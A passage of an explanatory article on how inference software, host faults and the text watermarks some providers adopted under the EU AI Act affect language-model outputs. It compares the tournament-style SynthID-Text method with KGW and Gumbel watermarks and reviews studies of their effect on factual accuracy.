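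Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, found larger differences on factual tests than on tests of social bias. Their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they let each program prepare the prompt its own way, whereas Pape and colleagues prepared it separately. For Llama 3.2 1B, adding LangChain, a layer that formats prompts, shifted scores by an average of 4.9 points, although the same copy of the model produced the answers. Replacing the standard program with vLLM shifted them by 0.1 points. A developer who sees a large drop in accuracy after changing software therefore has reason to check the prompt format before suspecting differences in arithmetic.

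### The DeepSeek V3.1 anomaly

Roig found a much larger gap in DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate in tests with 32,000 tokens of documents. The rate was 14.38% at three temperatures on one group of servers and 6.35% to 8.43% on the other. The first group had AMD chips and a vLLM version built in October 2025, while the second had Nvidia chips and a version downloaded in December.

Some evidence supports Roig's suspicion that the vLLM version was the cause. Seven other models ran on both kinds of chip, and their fabrication rates differed by at most 2.6 points, so AMD chips do not generally cause fabrication. Roig also recalls earlier, unpublished tests in which DeepSeek V3.1 did worse on the Nvidia chips until the vLLM versions matched.

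But the chips and the software versions changed together, so their effects cannot be separated in the published results. The AMD version was also a custom build with its own code for those chips. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a vLLM bug report in which an identical request returned different text depending on whether the server reused stored calculations, but only on AMD chips, not on Nvidia's. An old version alone does not fully explain the results, because DeepSeek V3.1 behaved normally on the AMD servers with 128,000 tokens of documents, where its rate ranged from 7.71% at a temperature of 0 to 9.79% at 1. Any fault must also have depended on the model and the length of the text.

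The identical rates could mean that the server ignored the temperature setting and always decoded greedily, since random draws at 0.4 and 0.7 would be unlikely to produce exactly as many errors as greedy decoding. But the rates should then have been close to the 6.35% that greedy decoding gave on the Nvidia servers. Either there were two faults, or one fault both made the rates identical and moved them away from 6.35%. Roig published the raw answers, so anyone can check whether the replies at the three temperatures match word for word. Running the December version of vLLM on the AMD servers would test the suspected cause directly.

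### Checking whether a host runs a model faithfully

Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, three changes at Anthropic reduced the quality of Claude Code's output. None of them would have appeared in a record of sampling settings. Two were deliberate product decisions, and the third was a bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, the code should have cleared its old reasoning once, but instead cleared it at every later turn.

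Customers can check a host of an open-weight model by comparing its output with that of a trusted copy. Token probabilities are a better test than whole answers, since a server that was working properly produced 80 different texts in the Feynman experiment. In Pape and colleagues' experiment, most programs' probabilities stayed within a relative difference of about 1% from the reference until the texts diverged. A much larger gap would suggest a compressed model, a different prompt format or a fault.

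Reported probabilities cannot reveal every fault, because they often leave out the effect of the sampling settings. A host could report the right probability for "Lyon" and still exclude it before sampling. To detect this, a customer has to count the wrong answers returned to questions on which the model is almost certain. If a fault makes 0.8% of such answers wrong, the customer needs about 370 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

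Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, but many closed models run on more than one platform. Both of the token-choice faults in 2025 affected Anthropic's own service but not Amazon's or Google's, so a customer who sent the same easy questions to all three could have noticed a difference. The requests would have had to come from several accounts and at different times of day, because a single tester whose requests always reached an unaffected server would have found nothing wrong.

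## Text watermarks: a change to sampling made for regulation

In 2026 some providers changed how their models choose tokens because European law now requires them to mark AI-generated text. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that a program can detect but a reader can't. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, and Google has marked text in Gemini since 2024. The method both companies describe should leave a model's average accuracy unchanged. Tests on prose support this, but a test of factual accuracy found small losses with a similar watermark and much larger losses with other types.

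### The marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make sure software can detect it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. Those who publish AI-generated text about certain matters of public interest have a separate duty. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that this duty does not apply if someone reviews the text and takes legal responsibility for it.

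About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply. Anthropic signed in July. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries the mark, which users can't turn off. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it, partly because even a low error rate would mean wrongly flagging a lot of text. In August 2026, OpenAI's marking still focused on images and audio.

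Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, asked why the company could not mark text only for European users. A reader replied that a provider can't know where a text will end up.

### One round of the tournament

Ordinary sampling uses a random number to choose among the candidate tokens. A watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the previous few tokens. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows the digits can tell afterwards that they were used.

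Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, developed at Google DeepMind. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. Combine the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token a score of 0 or 1, with a new set of scores for each round.
3. Draw candidates from the model's probabilities, after applying temperature, top-k and top-p. The same token can appear more than once.
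4. Pair the candidates. The higher score wins each pair, ties go to either at random, and the winners meet in the next round.

Suppose the painter question goes through one round, and the key gives Geneva and Marseille a score of 1 and the other cities 0. Geneva wins if both draws are Geneva (9%), if the other draw is Lyon or Turin (39%), or in half the cases where the other draw is Marseille (1.5%). Its probability rises from 30% to 49.5%. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the general formula:

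$$p' = p\,(1 + g - r)$$

Here $p$ is a token's probability before the round, $g$ is its score, and $r$ is the combined probability of all tokens with a score of 1, in this case 0.35.

| | Lyon | Geneva | Turin | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Geneva and Marseille score 1 | 0.325 | 0.495 | 0.0975 | 0.0825 |
| Lyon and Turin score 1 | 0.675 | 0.105 | 0.2025 | 0.0175 |
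| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The last row shows how a watermark can leave the probabilities unchanged on average. Every set of scores has an equally likely opposite, and each pair averages out to the model's own probabilities. A particular key can raise the probability of Geneva after one group of four tokens and of Lyon after another, but these changes cancel out over many contexts.

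This holds only when two candidates compete in each match. SynthID-Text can also run with more candidates per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the average probabilities. Google uses the two-candidate version in Gemini. Anthropic's statement that only the source of randomness changes is consistent with that version, but the company has not published its settings.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. That would mean drawing about a billion candidates per token, but software can apply the formula 30 times instead. On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, this added 0.57% to the time per token.

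### Why factual passages carry little watermark

To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores from the key and averages them. Tokens chosen without the key score 1 about half the time. In the painter example, the winner of the first round scores 1 about 66% of the time, averaged over all possible sets of scores. The difference becomes clear over several hundred such choices.

When the model is nearly certain of the next word, the key has little effect on which word is chosen. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". If that word has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, the winner scores 1 only 50.5% of the time, which is almost indistinguishable from unmarked text. Short factual answers and most computer code are therefore only weakly watermarked.

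Anthropic also says that the watermark isn't applied where another word would make a statement false. That is true in effect when the model gives the right word nearly all of the probability. But the tournament uses only probabilities, so it treats a choice between Lyon and Geneva the same as one between "overcast" and "grey". When more than one version of a fact has a substantial probability, the key can determine which one the model states. Without the watermark, an ordinary random draw would determine it, so the average chance of an error stays the same.

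### Repeated answers become more alike

The average doesn't show a problem that affects anyone who samples several answers to check whether they agree. If the scores depend only on the key and the last four tokens, they repeat whenever someone asks the painter question in the same words. After 30 rounds, one city usually has nearly all the probability. Ten requests could then return "Geneva" ten times, even though the model gives it a probability of only 0.30. A semantic entropy check would find no disagreement and accept the answer.

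Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard version makes separate responses less varied. A provider can limit this by remembering the contexts from earlier responses and sampling normally when one recurs. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, a 2026 test of watermarks on medical answers, the researchers calculated the seed only from the model's own output. This left the first four tokens of each answer unmarked, so a one-word answer would vary as usual. Anthropic has not disclosed how it handles repeated questions, so developers who rely on agreement between samples should test whether Claude's answers still vary.

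### Evidence on quality

In its largest test, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is strong evidence that users did not notice a decline, but weak evidence about accuracy, because someone who doesn't know where the painter was born can't mark down a wrong answer. In a smaller test that bears more directly on accuracy, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in correctness or in four other qualities. Anthropic reports that its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

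Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on Claude or Gemini, because neither is available without the watermark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, instead tested the two-competitor version of the public SynthID-Text code on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They generated a watermarked and an unmarked answer to each of 500 questions, then a second unmarked answer with a different random seed to measure how much two ordinary runs differ.

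On prose, the watermark changed the text no more than a new seed did. A language model judge preferred the watermarked answers 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's success rate was 61.4% without the watermark and 61.8% with it. Llama's fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a drop that sampling noise would not easily explain. The guarantee applies to the average over many keys, so one unlucky key might explain it. Nemecek and colleagues did not test factual accuracy separately.

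### Evidence on factual accuracy

Other watermarks change the average probabilities. The best known is KGW, named after its inventors, Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues. It uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and adds a fixed amount to every green token's logit. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, each is green half the time, and the amount added is 2. Averaged over all keys, the wrong token's probability rises to about 0.023, whereas a two-competitor tournament would leave it at 0.01.

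Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, compared six watermarks on 1,000 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They counted the answers that each watermark turned from right to wrong and subtracted those it turned from wrong to right. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted each one until a detector caught the same share of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The table gives the net accuracy loss for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

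| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The SynthID-style watermark did the least harm, and its losses were similar on a Mistral and a Qwen model. Still, a method that preserves the average probabilities should not cause a net loss over many keys. The 90% target may have required a stronger version than the one Google describes. In Nemecek and colleagues' test, the two-competitor version was detected in only 56% to 59% of 400-token passages at the same false-alarm rate. At the 50% level, the loss was equivalent to five questions in 1,000, which could be chance.

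Ye and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. The watermark can directly make a wrong date more likely, or it can change an earlier word, such as "meeting" to "session". The model then attends less to the passage and writes 21 May instead of 12 May. With KGW, the second cause dominated after about 70 tokens. Exempting factual tokens from the watermark and increasing the model's attention to the relevant facts reduced KGW's loss at 90% detection from 12.9 points to 0.9, and the SynthID-style loss from 2.7 to 0.4. DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, reduced KGW's loss only to 9.6.

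Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested how KGW and a Gumbel watermark affect answers from memory. The Gumbel watermark adds noise derived from the key to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. They did not test SynthID-Text. At a temperature of 1, both watermarks lowered TruthfulQA scores on all four main models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, and KGW lowered them more. Among larger models, Mistral Small 24B became considerably less truthful, while Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 27B barely changed.

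The Gumbel result is surprising because that watermark also preserves the average probabilities. Verma and colleagues argue that fixing the random choices still changes the course of each answer. But such changes should help about as often as they hurt, unless something biases them in one direction. Repetition could do this, because when the same few tokens recur within an answer, the key leads to the same choice again, which can produce loops. SynthID-Text avoids this by sampling normally whenever a context recurs within a response.

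Verma and colleagues restored the scores by generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one that a separate model scored highest. However, they compared this answer with a single unwatermarked one. Choosing the best of several unwatermarked answers would probably have raised that score too.

Medical text may be especially vulnerable, since one changed token can alter a dose. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025) found that watermarked medical text lost accuracy while remaining coherent, so tests of fluency alone would miss this loss.

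### Custom settings on older Claude models

Anthropic warns that text from six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k, but it does not explain why. Part of the reason could be that the key has less effect on which token is chosen when the temperature is low. In the painter example, the first-round winner scores 1 about 66% of the time at a temperature of 1, 62% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.

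Anthropic gave two reasons for withdrawing the settings from newer models, and neither concerned the watermark.

### A fuller explanation than other settings received

Anthropic explained the watermark in far more detail than its other decoding choices, publishing the general method, the legal reason, the affected models and the main limits of detection. In its October 2026 release note for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic warned that the temperature, top-p and top-k settings can return errors but gave no reason. Yet losing those settings takes away a developer's control over randomness, while the watermark is meant to leave the probabilities unchanged.

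The law probably explains some of the difference, since it requires providers to mark text but not to justify a default temperature. Public pressure may explain more. Some users cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark, and a tool meant to remove it collected more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although there was no published evidence that it worked.

Even so, Anthropic has not disclosed the number of rounds, how it assigns keys, or whether it switches the watermark off when the model is nearly certain. Only approved organisations, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, can use its detector, and a detector can't show whether the watermark changed an answer. Nemecek and colleagues propose that providers release matched outputs with and without the watermark, which they could produce by changing one configuration setting. If the prompts were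 questions with known answers, outsiders could measure whether the watermark changes how often Claude states something false.
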